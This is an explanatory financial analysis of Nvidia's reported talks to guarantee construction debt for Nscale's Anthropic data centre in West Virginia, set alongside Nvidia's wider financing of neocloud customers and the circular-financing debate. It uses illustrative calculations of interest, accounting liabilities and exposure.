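Nvidia is unusually well placed to find a new operator for the site. It knows which cloud companies want its chips, and it has an in-house team that helps neoclouds find sites with available power, according to 龙. The new operator could perhaps keep Anthropic as the tenant, if it could still meet the contract's deadlines and Anthropic agreed to the change. The operator would also have to pay for the chips, which the guarantee doesn't cover and which cost several times as much as the shell.

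### How much interest would Nscale save?

Loans for AI equipment this year give a rough idea of how much a strong backer can lower interest rates. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) lists an $8.5 billion CoreWeave loan at 7%, which relied on a contract with Meta, and financing at 8.28% that relied on SpaceX's credit. Fermi, a data centre developer, paid between 12.3% and 16.9% on loans secured by the turbines and other equipment they financed.

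Suppose that Nscale could borrow its $5 billion at 7% with an investment-grade rating and 12% without one. Once it had drawn the whole loan, it would save

$5 billion × (12% − 7%) = $250 million a year.

Nscale would save less during construction because it would borrow the money gradually. If it spent steadily over a two-year build, its average debt would be about $2.5 billion, so it would save around $250 million in total.

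The 12% is a guess, and Fermi's loans paid for things other than a building shell. Still, savings of this size would be valuable to a company that took in $307.5 million in the first nine months of 2026, though they are small next to the $30 billion or more that Nscale has to raise for the project. The bigger benefit may be getting the loan at all, because without a guarantor Nscale might not be able to borrow $5 billion for the shell at 12% or any other rate it could afford.

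### How the promise would appear in Nvidia's accounts

The main US accounting standard for guarantees, ASC 460, generally requires a guarantor to record a liability equal to the guarantee's fair value when it makes the guarantee, even if it charges nothing for it. The fair value is roughly the fee an unrelated company would charge for the same guarantee.

Suppose that Nvidia had a 5% chance of having to pay Nscale's lenders, and that the average payment would be $3 billion. The expected cost is

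5% × $3 billion = $150 million.

An unrelated guarantor would want a bit more than that for taking the risk, so Nvidia might record a liability of around $200 million and reduce it as the risk passed. If it later became probable that Nvidia would have to pay, and Nvidia could estimate the amount, it would have to record the expected loss. Stricter rules for guarantees that work like ordinary loan insurance require the guarantor to allow for expected losses from the beginning. Nvidia's accountants would have to decide which treatment fits a promise that covers both a building's value and missed payments.

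Nvidia would also have to account for what it gets in return for the guarantee. If Nscale paid a fee, the fee would balance the liability. If the guarantee was part of a deal to sell chips, Nvidia might have to treat some of the chip revenue as payment for the guarantee, which would slightly lower its reported chip sales.

An exception applies to guarantees that meet the accounting definition of a derivative, a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. The holder has to revalue these every quarter. In its August report, Nvidia refers readers to its note on derivatives for more about its existing guarantees to AI cloud companies, which suggests that it treats at least some of them as derivatives.

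The most useful number for outsiders is the maximum exposure, the most a guarantor could have to pay. ASC 460 requires companies to disclose it without subtracting anything they might recover, for example by selling the building. In August Nvidia put its maximum at $108.5 billion, made up of $105 billion for Ohio and $3.5 billion for the leases of several AI cloud companies. In the invented example, the maximum would be at least $4 billion, about twenty times the liability on Nvidia's balance sheet, because the liability is an estimate of the cost rather than the worst case.

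### When would investors find out?

Nvidia disclosed the Ohio guarantee the day it announced the deal, in a Form 8-K, which US companies file to report important events between quarterly reports. The State of AI notes that Nvidia filed it under Item 2.03, which covers new financial obligations, including ones that don't appear in full on the balance sheet. Companies normally have four business days to report these obligations.

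The rule applies only to material obligations, meaning those large enough to matter to investors. A $105 billion guarantee plainly met that test, but $5.5 billion is less than 2% of the $320 billion of assets Nvidia held when its quarter ended in late July, and less than a tenth of that quarter's profit. Nvidia could reasonably decide that a guarantee for Nscale didn't need its own filing.

In that case the first sign might be an increase in the $3.5 billion that Nvidia reports for unnamed AI cloud companies. Nscale is likely to be the better source. If its IPO goes ahead, it would have to describe a guarantee this large in its prospectus, because the information would be essential to potential investors.

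### What nobody has reported

News outlets haven't reported most of the terms that would determine how much risk Nvidia is taking. None has reported a cap on the guarantee, so Nvidia's maximum exposure can't be calculated. Nor has any reported how long the guarantee would last. It might end when the building opens, when Nscale repays the construction loan, or many years later. The Ohio guarantees can last for 20 years but end early if OpenAI gets a good enough credit rating, and Nscale might get a similar clause.

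It is also unknown whether Nscale would pay a fee. In the invented example, a fee of 5% a year would cancel the interest saving, so Nvidia would have to charge less or be compensated another way. In Ohio, Nvidia got a stake in SB Energy and a promise that the site would use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions, for at least 20 years.

Nobody has reported a similar condition for West Virginia. Anthropic's building is due to hold Vera Rubin chips, so an exclusivity clause would change little at first. It would matter more when those chips needed replacing, or if Anthropic left. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and a rule against installing them would make the site less attractive to two of the few companies that could afford to take it over. The clause would protect Nvidia's future sales but lower the resale value that Nvidia had guaranteed.

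The lenders also haven't been named, and the order in which everyone would get paid hasn't been disclosed. If Nvidia stepped in and spent $2 billion finishing the shell, it would want that money back before Nscale's shareholders received anything. The construction lenders would want to be repaid before Nvidia. Whoever later lends against the chips will want assurance that a dispute over the building can't stop the computers from running, because Anthropic's payments depend on the computers running.

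## What did Jensen Huang mean by telling Nscale to "try less sleep"?

A week before the talks with Nscale became public, Huang told reporters in Berlin that he had urged the company to work day and night to get its late data centres running. He was talking about slow construction. At the same press conference, he said that neoclouds were short of money. A guarantee would help much more with that shortage than with construction delays.

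### Where the words come from

"Try less sleep" comes from the headline of Dina's 31 October article on the guarantee talks. The fullest account of Huang's remarks about Nscale is a Chinese article, 金融界's *新云厂商终将跨过难关”！黄仁勋谈Nscale赶工困境，强调AI算力需求依旧强劲* (2026), which covers a press conference on 22 October at GTC Berlin, an Nvidia conference for developers and investors. Huang recalled saying, in words translated back into English here, "Come on, guys, do a good job, work day and night." He added that this was all he had told them.

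"Try less sleep" and "work day and night" give the same advice and probably come from the same remark. A Chinese reporter could easily have translated a line about sleeping less with the idiom 夜以继日, which means working day and night. But Huang also spoke to the broadcaster CNBC that Thursday, according to Dina's *Huang* (2026), and he may have used the English phrase there or somewhere else. So only "work day and night" has a firm date and place.

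### Good customers, not enough money

Huang was defending other struggling neoclouds as well as Nscale. Some of Nscale's sites had suffered delays, equipment faults and power shortages, and investors were questioning the $30 billion valuation it hoped for in its IPO. Huang said he was very confident that the companies would find a solution, because they had excellent customers and very strong demand and just needed working capital.

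Huang similarly told CNBC that demand for neoclouds was "off the chart" but that they needed far more capital than was available (Robbins, 2026, *Neoclouds Secure Record Funds as Nvidia’s Huang Says More Investment Is Required*).

Working capital usually means the cash a company needs to pay its bills until its customers pay. A bakery, for example, buys flour before it sells bread. Nscale also has to pay for a building and chips long before Anthropic pays for computing power. But it needed at least $30 billion for Anthropic's building, more than the whole company was worth, so "working capital" makes the problem sound much smaller and more routine than it is.

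Most of the money will have to be debt. Robbins reports that venture capital funds put $6.6 billion into neoclouds in roughly the first ten months of 2026, already 51% more than in all of 2025. Nscale's March funding round made up nearly a third of the 2026 total. Even the full $6.6 billion would cover only 22% of the $30 billion.

Huang's point about good customers fits Nscale fairly well, because Microsoft and Anthropic account for 85% of its backlog. But more cash may not be enough for every neocloud. ChronoScale, a smaller one, billed $41.5 million in the three months to 31 August and spent $45.6 million providing the service, according to Second Order's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). Nscale's direct costs also exceeded its revenue in the first half of the year. A young company can grow out of such losses, but if it can't, more capital only prolongs them.

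### Was Nscale building too slowly?

Huang thought people had become impatient. An infrastructure company might once have taken three years to build a data centre, he said, but now everyone attacks a builder that can't get one running in six months.

This doesn't describe Nscale's situation very well. Nscale signed the Anthropic contract in August 2026, and the first chips are due to start running in late 2027, so Anthropic has already accepted a wait of more than a year. Six months might be enough to fill an existing building with computers but is very little time to build a campus with its own power plant.

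Nscale's British project at Loughton faces years of delay because the grid can't supply enough power, according to *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (Cawley, 2026). Longer hours on the building site would not have solved this, and the criticism of the project is not mainly due to impatience.

The day before the press conference, Huang presented a product aimed at slow construction, the DSX Pod, which is a small data centre in something like a shipping container. The servers, cabling and plumbing arrive installed and tested, and the customer connects the pod to power and to other pods. Huang said this would cut the time needed to set up a data centre from months to days, according to *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector and offers tools* (McHugh, 2026). The pod might well speed up the last stage of a project, but it needs electricity, and Nscale still has to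 build the power plant at Monarch.

Huang was right that speed matters, though. Anthropic's contract is worth about $7.4 billion a year, so each month of delay postpones roughly $620 million of revenue. Interest keeps building up in the meantime, and would come to about $32 million a month on $5.5 billion of construction debt at 7%.

Delays can also hold up a neocloud's funding. Lambda, another neocloud, has loans that pay out only as each data hall switches on, according to Second Order. If a hall opens late, the money arrives late, which can soon leave the company short of cash.

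### How hard was it to borrow that October?

Huang was speaking during a bad month for AI shares. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks large US-listed chip companies, had just had its longest losing run since 2008, 金融界 reported. Many days of falling prices can still add up to a small loss, so this alone doesn't make October 2026 comparable to the financial crisis. Investors were worried about rising borrowing costs and whether investment in AI infrastructure would ever earn a return.

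Shares in the neoclouds CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by 15% to 20% in a week, and the yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15%, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer would earn at today's price, so it rises when the price falls. For example, a five-year bond that pays 9% interest would yield 15% if its price fell to about 80 cents on the dollar. CoreWeave doesn't pay more on bonds it has already sold, but the yield is a good guide to what investors would charge for new ones.

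Nscale could not afford to build Anthropic's data centre at that rate. Suppose again that it borrowed the whole $30 billion and repaid a sixth of it each year. At 15%, the interest would be

15% × ($30 + 25 + 20 + 15 + 10 + 5 billion) = $15.75 billion.

Anthropic's payments exceed the $30 billion by only $14.6 billion, so Nscale would lose money even before paying for fuel or staff. If interest were its only expense, it would break even at a rate of about 14%.

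Nscale would probably not have to pay 15% on all its borrowing. CoreWeave itself got a loan at 7% this year by relying on a contract with Meta. Timing may explain part of the gap between 7% and 15%, if the loan closed before the market fell. But the gap also suggests that lenders trust the neoclouds' customers much more than they trust the neoclouds, which is roughly what Huang was saying.

Some neoclouds were still borrowing, but on awkward terms. Nebius took a $3.5 billion, 364-day bridge loan from Citi, Second Order reported on 25 October. A bridge loan is one that the borrower expects to repay with longer-term debt. Citi's margin over the benchmark interest rate rises every 90 days, which gives Nebius a strong reason to repay early. Meanwhile, investors in high-yield debt were waiting for the US midterm elections to pass.

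A loan like this would suit the West Virginia project poorly. If Nscale had taken one out in October 2026, the loan would have fallen due in October 2027, around the time Anthropic's first chips were supposed to start running. Nscale would have needed a new lender before it had much, if any, income from the building.

Some investors stayed away from neoclouds because of the price. John Pearce, the chief investment officer of a large Australian pension fund, stayed out of the listing that Firmus, an Australian neocloud, withdrew that month. He said that Firmus had a compelling story but not "a compelling valuation", Dina reported. Nscale's investors seem to have had similar doubts. By November they were suggesting a value of $16 billion to $19 billion, far below the $30 billion it had hoped for, and 界面's *英国AI云服务商Nscale据报考虑推迟350亿美元IPO* (2026) reported that executives were considering whether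 to delay the IPO until 2027. So some of the shortage Huang described was a disagreement about price. An IPO at a lower valuation might have gone ahead, though it would have raised less money.

### Which problem would the guarantee solve?

The guarantee is mainly an answer to the shortage of capital.

| Nscale's problem | Would longer hours help? | Would the guarantee help? |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders won't fund the shell at an affordable rate | No | Yes, this is its main purpose |
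| Builders or suppliers might not get paid | No | Yes, if Nvidia covers missed payments |
| Installation and testing run late | Yes | Only a little |
| Permits are unresolved | No | No |
| The chips have no funding | No | Only indirectly |

The guarantee could still speed up construction somewhat. Power plant equipment can take a long time to arrive, and a supplier is more likely to accept an order if it knows that Nscale has the money. The guarantee would also give Nvidia a direct financial stake in the schedule, and Huang more reason to press Nscale to work faster, because Nvidia might have to take over the site if Nscale fell too far behind.

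The bottom row matters most because chips make up most of the cost. The guarantee doesn't cover the chips, but lenders may be more willing to fund them once they can see that the building will be finished.

Huang doesn't seem to think every neocloud needs this kind of help. He had said the week before that CoreWeave would not need another Nvidia guarantee, Parekh wrote. According to Dina, one investor told The Information that Anthropic's involvement was probably why Nvidia wanted to keep the West Virginia project on track. That seems plausible, since Anthropic is a far more valuable customer to Nvidia than Nscale is.

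Negotiations over billions of dollars usually take more than a week, so Nvidia and Nscale may already have been talking when Huang met reporters in Berlin. If they were, he had good reason to describe Nscale as a sound company that was only short of cash, because he would have wanted lenders to believe it.

His opinion was also unusually influential inside Nvidia. The Information's *Nscale, Firmus Deals Hinge on Nvidia Extending Investment Sprint*, an article prompted by his sudden resignation in November, attributed the company's backing of small cloud providers largely to Huang's determination to keep demand for its chips strong.

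### Musk expects many neoclouds to fail

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, was much gloomier. He warned that the more than 200 neoclouds could fail or merge on a large scale, according to *Elon Musk, Jensen Huang clash over neocloud survival* (Liang, 2026). Huang said in Berlin that demand had exceeded expectations and that the shortage of funds would eventually pass.

Huang's best evidence is Nvidia's sales. Customers other than the largest cloud companies, mostly neoclouds and large businesses, bought about $40 billion of its data centre products in the quarter that ended in July, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to Parekh. Nscale has also found new customers after losing old ones. But chip sales don't show that neoclouds can rent out the chips at a profit, and they are weaker evidence still when Nvidia has helped to pay for some of the purchases.

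Musk's warning, as Liang summarises it, is a forecast without supporting figures. The bond market partly supports it, since a yield above 15% on CoreWeave's bonds means investors see a serious chance of default even at one of the largest neoclouds. Many smaller neoclouds have also barely started earning revenue. QumulusAI billed $6.7 million in its June quarter and later valued its signed contracts at $523.4 million, according to Second Order.

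David Yakobovitch, a partner at the investment firm DataPower Capital, is a more persuasive witness. His firm owns shares in Nscale, so he has good reason to promote neoclouds. Yet he told Robbins that he expected a wave of consolidation, with Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft buying some neoclouds at "big discounts". He thought companies that don't own their infrastructure were most at risk.

Huang and Musk both have money at stake. Huang's Nvidia sells chips to neoclouds and owns shares in several of them. Musk's SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic, so it competes with Nscale for the same customer.

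Huang's and Musk's forecasts could also both be right. AI companies could want all the computing power they can get, as Huang expects, even if most of the 200 neoclouds fail, as Musk expects, because stronger companies would buy the failed companies' sites and chips and keep renting them out. Nscale has better prospects than most, with its own site in West Virginia and a contract with Anthropic. But if it couldn't raise the money to build there, it would be an obvious target for a cheap takeover.

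## How else does Nvidia finance its customers?

Nvidia supported its customers in other ways long before the Nscale talks. It buys their shares, guarantees their rent, promises to buy computing power they can't sell, and helps them borrow against its chips. The Information, in *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*, called the company "something of a central bank" for the businesses taking its chips beyond the technology giants.

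Nvidia pays for shares immediately, but most of the rest of the $170 billion consists of promises that may never cost it anything.

### Buying shares

When Nvidia buys new shares in a company, it pays cash upfront, whereas under a debt guarantee it pays only if the borrower defaults. The company never has to repay the cash, and Nvidia can lose all of it if the company fails.

Nvidia's investment also helps a customer borrow. Parekh explains that lenders typically won't fund the full price of a project or its chips, and shareholders' money helps to cover the rest. In 2025 Nscale was seeking two dollars of loans for every dollar from other investors. At that ratio, a neocloud that received $500 million from Nvidia could borrow $1 billion and spend $1.5 billion in total.

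Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to July 2026, up from $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025, and had agreed to invest another $25 billion. The two main entries for shares on its July balance sheet total about $94 billion. Dina puts the value of its shares in companies that buy its chips slightly higher, at $99 billion.

Little of this money has gone directly to neoclouds. According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia has announced investments of nearly $50 billion in the leading AI developers. Its holdings include OpenAI and Anthropic. It has invested or agreed to invest a little over $7 billion in AI cloud providers.

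Nvidia recorded gains of $23.7 billion on these shares in the six months to July, about a sixth of its profit before tax. Much of that is unrealised, since it sold only $7.2 billion of shares in that time, and a fall in AI companies' valuations would turn some of the gains into losses.

Nvidia has been asked to put more money into Firmus, the Australian neocloud that withdrew its listing in October. Firmus had hoped to raise as much as $5.5 billion at a valuation of about $30 billion. It then tried to raise at least $2 billion privately, Parekh wrote, and Nvidia discussed investing hundreds of millions, which would leave at least half to other investors. Nvidia had already joined Firmus's last three funding rounds, so another investment would be weak evidence that Firmus had won over the investors who turned down its listing.

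### Guaranteeing the rent

Many neoclouds rent their data centres. Like a lender, a landlord who builds one for a young company takes a risk, because the tenant may fail long before its rent has covered the cost of the building. Nvidia guarantees some of these leases, agreeing to pay the landlord if the neocloud defaults. This lets the neocloud rent a building that the landlord might otherwise have let only to a richer tenant.

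In July, the most Nvidia could have owed on these guarantees was $3.5 billion. That amount falls as the neoclouds pay their rent over five to seven years. The neoclouds have also placed $712 million in escrow, where a third party holds it in case they default. That would cover about a fifth of the maximum.

Nvidia already supports $860 million of Nscale's lease obligations in this way. If Nvidia included that amount in the $3.5 billion July figure, it would be nearly a quarter of the total.

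Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio uses the same idea at thirty times the scale. If OpenAI's leasing company defaults, Nvidia may have to pay up to $105 billion. The guarantee covers only defined portions of the lease and power payments, so the landlord still carries some risk. In effect, OpenAI is relying on Nvidia's credit rating until its own is good enough.

The condition that the campus use only Nvidia's AI equipment could be worth a great deal. The planning documents for Nscale's Monarch campus allow $47 billion for chips across 1.35 gigawatts. At the same cost per gigawatt, the 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio would need

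4.25 × ($47 billion ÷ 1.35) ≈ $148 billion

of chips, and OpenAI would probably have to replace them at least once during a 20-year lease. OpenAI might have bought many of those chips from Nvidia anyway, so the guarantee didn't necessarily win Nvidia $148 billion of extra sales. But it does keep out competitors whose chips might be better or cheaper in ten years' time.

Nvidia has an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts at the site, which would add about $94 billion to the deal at the same amount per gigawatt.

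Nvidia had considered a much larger commitment. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) described a 10-gigawatt project that could cost more than $500 billion including chips. The Wall Street Journal had also reported that Nvidia might finance $350 billion of chip purchases for OpenAI, but the guarantee Nvidia announced in August doesn't pay for chips. According to Technopolis News, Kress reportedly cut the guarantee to its final size after pushing back against Huang's increasingly ambitious deals.

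### Signing the lease itself

Nvidia has also signed leases worth $20 billion, as the tenant, on data centres that it wants other companies to use. The leases last about 15 years and should begin between early 2027 and early 2029, depending on when builders finish. Jon Peddie Research quotes Kress as saying that Nvidia expects to reassign the leases to third parties.

The eventual user gets space in a building it might not have been able to secure alone. Nvidia takes on more risk than it would with a guarantee, because it owes rent from the start of the lease, not only after a default, unless another company takes over. Even then, a tenant that transfers a lease can remain liable if the new tenant stops paying, unless the landlord agrees otherwise. Nvidia hasn't named the companies it has in mind.

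### Promising to buy unsold computing power

A neocloud with a building full of chips can still struggle to borrow, because lenders don't know whether customers will keep renting the chips. Nvidia addresses this with capacity commitments, which are promises to buy computing power that the neocloud cannot sell to others.

Nvidia's best-known arrangement of this kind is with CoreWeave. In September 2025, CoreWeave disclosed an order, initially worth $6.3 billion, that requires Nvidia to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until April 2032. Spread evenly, that is a little less than $1 billion a year.

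Suppose Nvidia promises to pay up to $1 billion a year for a neocloud's computing power. In a good year, other customers buy all of it for $1.1 billion, and Nvidia pays nothing. In a bad year, other customers buy only 60% of it, at the price Nvidia agreed to pay, and Nvidia pays $400 million for the rest. The neocloud gets at least $1 billion either way, which is what its lenders care about.

Nvidia's July-quarter filing describes agreements of this kind worth $36 billion in total. They are quite generous to the neoclouds, which can stop supplying Nvidia whenever they find a customer who will pay more. In return for protecting the neoclouds when demand is weak, Nvidia gets a share of what those other customers pay if the agreements' conditions are met.

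In June Nvidia also agreed to backstop Firmus's purchase of an estimated $15 billion of server racks, containing at least 170,000 Nvidia chips, in exchange for part of the revenue. Even with the backstop, Firmus was looking for at least $2 billion after its failed listing, which suggests that protection against weak sales can't replace investors' money. Nvidia has since started offering neoclouds support for shorter periods in exchange for a smaller cut of their revenue, according to Parekh.

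Unlike a lease guarantee, a capacity commitment can cost Nvidia money when the neocloud is healthy but demand for computing power is weak. Nvidia also gets computing power in return, which it can use for its own research. It might not need that much, though, especially if several neoclouds had spare capacity at once.

Nvidia also rents computing power for its own research, including work on its Nemotron AI models. Those contracts were worth another $29 billion in July. CoreWeave has also benefited through Project Osprey, a $1.3 billion deal in which Nvidia rented back its own chips. Nvidia was CoreWeave's second-largest customer around that time.

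### Helping customers borrow against chips

A neocloud can borrow against its chips, which the lender can take and sell if the neocloud defaults. Lambda, a neocloud in which Nvidia has invested, borrowed $917 million in August to buy Nvidia's chips, according to *Nvidia talks to insurers about loans backed by its AI chips* (Dina, 2026). It later signed a $1 billion private debt deal for another purchase from Nvidia.

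But chips lose value much faster than houses. Suppose a lender provides $700 million towards chips costing $1 billion. Two years later, the neocloud has repaid $200 million and defaults on the other $500 million. If the chips now sell for $350 million, the lender loses $150 million.

Nvidia has talked to insurers about covering that kind of loss, the Financial Times reported in September. Under one proposal, the insurer would pay the lender the missing $150 million. The neocloud would get a cheaper or larger loan, and Nvidia would sell more chips without guaranteeing the whole debt itself. Nvidia has been working on a possible structure with Howden Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers. It has also considered joining groups of insurers, hedge funds and asset managers to back deals, and would presumably keep some of the risk if it did. The talks were at an early stage and may not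 lead to a deal.

Insurers need to know how much a chip will be worth in several years, and Nvidia has given at least one of them its own data on this. The data is useful because few others know the market so well. But Nvidia benefits from high estimates, and it also decides when to release the better chips that reduce the value of older ones.

Even if a policy were sound, it might be hard to buy enough cover. Many large insurers have already reached their limit for exposure to AI companies, according to Lee Harris, the Financial Times' insurance correspondent, and the insurance industry is small compared with the amounts going into AI. Insurers could also face many claims at once, because a glut of computing power would lower the price of everybody's chips at the same time. House fires are easier to insure because they mostly happen separately, so thousands of premiums can pay for a few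 losses.

Nvidia has also partnered with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, Fortune reported. That money would come from others, so it shouldn't be counted as support from Nvidia.

Nvidia's simplest form of financing is letting customers pay later. Customers usually pay soon after delivery, but Nvidia has given some investment-grade buyers between 90 days and a year to pay on orders for large data centres. At 5% interest, waiting a year to pay for a $1 billion order saves the buyer about $50 million. Neoclouds need the extra time most, but most of them would find it hard to qualify.

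### What is in the $170 billion?

The Information's total consists of up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments, plus more than $7 billion invested in AI cloud providers. Four figures in Nvidia's July-quarter filing add up to exactly $164.5 billion, so The Information almost certainly used those.

| Type of support | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees for OpenAI's Ohio campus | $105 billion | 61% |
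| Commitments to buy unsold computing power | $36 billion | 21% |
| Leases that Nvidia expects to pass on | $20 billion | 12% |
| Investments in AI cloud providers | Just over $7 billion | 4% |
| Guarantees of AI cloud companies' leases | $3.5 billion | 2% |
| Total | About $171.5 billion | 100% |

The Information's headline says the money is on the line "for neoclouds", which is only partly right. The biggest item supports OpenAI, an AI developer, and the filing doesn't name the companies that will take over the $20 billion of leases. What clearly supports neoclouds is

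$36 billion + $7 billion + $3.5 billion = $46.5 billion,

or 27% of the total. That is still a lot of money, but it's a rather different story from $170 billion.

The total also depends heavily on one deal, the Ohio guarantees, which Nvidia signed in August, after its quarter ended but in time for the filing. Without them, its guarantees and commitments would have been $59.5 billion.

The total also leaves out most of Nvidia's shareholdings. Including the nearly $50 billion for AI developers would bring it to more than $220 billion. That larger figure better reflects how much Nvidia has at stake in its customers, but the guarantees alone are a better guide to what it might have to pay if some of them default.

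### How much could the guarantees cost?

By November, the maximum on Nvidia's guarantees had risen from $108.5 billion to $118 billion in a quarter, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). The Ohio part was still $105 billion, so the maximum on everything else grew from $3.5 billion to $13 billion.

If Nvidia's other commitments had stayed the same, the $164.5 billion would now be $174 billion, and The Information's full total about $181 billion. These figures are rough, since the capacity commitments and leases may have changed too. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) gives a much larger figure, $540 billion, but it includes commitments to suppliers as well as customers. In July Nvidia had promised $279 billion for supplies such as memory and for factory capacity.

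The $118 billion is the most Nvidia could have to pay under the guarantees, not what it owes or is forecast to pay. It had paid nothing under them by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

Nvidia would owe the maximum on its neocloud lease guarantees only if every tenant defaulted. Neoclouds' fortunes are closely related, so the chance of this is much higher than it would be if they defaulted independently. For example, if Nvidia guaranteed ten leases and each tenant independently had a 5% chance of defaulting, the chance of all ten defaulting would be about one in ten trillion.

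Kress told analysts in August that "risk is limited", Parekh reported. She argued that Nvidia could send its chips to other customers and that its commitments wouldn't all fall due together. The filing supports her on timing, since Nvidia's capacity commitments and leases for others come to no more than $9 billion in any fiscal year up to early 2031. However, $26 billion falls due after that. Her argument about moving chips holds up well if one customer fails, but it is much weaker if many do.

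Nvidia's current profits could also cover large losses. It earned $65.3 billion in the October quarter, and at that rate it would earn the whole $118 billion in less than two quarters. It spent $28.1 billion on dividends and share buybacks that quarter, and its board has authorised another $227 billion of buybacks. A $5.5 billion guarantee for Nscale would raise the $118 billion maximum by less than 5%.

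However, Nvidia's support could cost more than $118 billion in total, because that figure leaves out the $36 billion of capacity commitments, the $20 billion of leases and the shares. The commitments and leases can cost Nvidia money even if no customer defaults.

### Why does Nvidia do this?

Nvidia's largest traditional customers are trying to rely less on it. 龙 notes that Google, Microsoft and Amazon are speeding up work on their own server chips. They still buy large numbers of Nvidia's chips, but each new chip of their own gives them an alternative and more leverage on price.

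Most neoclouds have no chips of their own design and rent out Nvidia's to companies that might otherwise go to Google or Amazon. Customers other than the largest cloud companies provided 45% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the July quarter. Estrada (2026) reports that Nvidia's CFO put the share at about half. According to 龙, Nvidia changed how it reports revenue this summer to draw attention to neoclouds' contribution. If many neoclouds failed, Nvidia would depend more on the companies designing alternatives to its products.

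Nvidia's supply commitments probably matter too. They rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of these, but it now has a strong reason to make sure customers have somewhere to put the chips, because a neocloud can't use them without a building and electricity. Nvidia describes finding land, power and shells as a critical phase of building AI infrastructure.

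Nvidia has a more specific reason to help Nscale because the data centre is for Anthropic, which runs its Claude models on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as on Nvidia's. Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in the company and announced that Anthropic would run on Nvidia's systems for the first time, starting with 1 gigawatt of capacity.

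It makes sense for Anthropic to use chips from several makers, because it can get more computing power when supply is short and no single supplier can charge whatever it likes. But this also means that Anthropic, a large and fast-growing customer of Nvidia, can buy its next chips from another maker even though Nvidia owns some of its shares.

Filling the building with Vera Rubin chips would commit Anthropic to using Nvidia's chips for 460 megawatts of computing over six years. Those chips would cost about $16 billion, based on the chip cost in Monarch's planning documents, or roughly three times the estimated guarantee. If Nscale can't build the data centre, Anthropic will still need the computing power and might get some of it from Google or Amazon instead. These numbers are consistent with the investor's view, which 龙 also reports, that Anthropic is Nvidia's main reason for helping Nscale.

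### How is the Nscale proposal different?

Each kind of support deals with a different thing that can go wrong.

| Support | When Nvidia pays | Who gets the money | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | When it invests | The customer | Firmus, still under discussion in October |
| Lease guarantee | The tenant defaults | The landlord | OpenAI's Ohio campus |
| Lease for another company | The lease starts and nobody has taken it over | The landlord | Unnamed companies |
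| Capacity commitment | Other customers don't buy the computing power | The neocloud | CoreWeave |
| Insurance for chip loans | Only if it takes a share of the risk | The lender | None signed; Lambda has the kind of loan it might cover |
| Proposed Nscale guarantee | Nscale misses construction payments, or the building is worth too little | Nscale's builders and lenders | Anthropic's West Virginia building |

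龙 reports that Nvidia's earlier deals usually covered a customer's lease or chip financing, whereas the Nscale guarantee would directly support power and construction costs. That is mostly right, but the form of the guarantee is less new than this suggests. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center* calls the Ohio contract a "residual value guaranty" too, and says it covers construction, power and transmission costs.

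The proposed guarantee is new mainly because Nvidia would cover the failure of the landlord, Nscale, during construction, instead of guaranteeing the rent of the tenant, Anthropic. A capacity commitment would pay nothing at that stage, because Nscale would have no computing power to sell.

Nscale would also be getting several kinds of support at once. Nvidia has committed $2 billion to its pre-IPO funding round and supports $860 million of its leases. With a $5.5 billion guarantee, Nvidia would have

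$2 billion + $0.86 billion + $5.5 billion ≈ $8.4 billion

at stake in Nscale, on top of the shares it already owned. That is about half of what investors recently thought the whole company was worth. The guarantee might be needed only if Nscale was in serious trouble, and in that case Nvidia would probably be losing money on its shares and notes at the same time.

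## Is Nvidia paying for its own sales, and who loses if AI demand falls?

Nvidia is paying for some of its own sales. Most of the cash Nscale would spend on chips would come from other companies, but Nscale might be unable to finance a building for those chips without Nvidia's guarantee. Critics call this circular financing, in which a seller gives its customers money or credit that they use to buy its products.

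The charge that Nvidia is paying for its own sales predates the Nscale talks. In *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*, Smith (2025) discussed it a month after Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which committed to fill data centres with millions of Nvidia's chips. In *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, Foroohar (2026) compares Nvidia's vendor financing (a seller's loans, guarantees or investments that help its customers buy its products) to a Jenga tower that might collapse.

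If a car dealer gives a customer $20,000 to buy a $20,000 car, the dealer has in effect given away the car. If the dealer instead co-signs the customer's bank loan, it receives $20,000 of the bank's money and the sale is real, but it may have to repay the bank later. A dealer that co-signs for everyone will sell a lot of cars, but investors can't tell from its sales figures how many of the buyers could have borrowed without help.

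Nvidia's support for Nscale is mostly like co-signing a loan. The accusation is therefore that Nvidia's sales reflect what customers can buy with Nvidia backing their debt, and investors may mistake this for what customers can afford alone.

### Following the money in West Virginia

| Stage | Who pays | Who receives it | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the shell | Construction lenders, perhaps $5.5 billion | Builders and equipment suppliers | Outside lenders relying on Nvidia's guarantee |
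| Buying the chips | Nscale, about $16 billion or more | Mostly Nvidia | Other lenders and Nscale's investors, including Nvidia |
| Renting the computing power | Anthropic, about $7.4 billion a year | Nscale | Anthropic's customers and investors, including Nvidia |
| Repaying the debt | Nscale | Both groups of lenders | Anthropic's rent |

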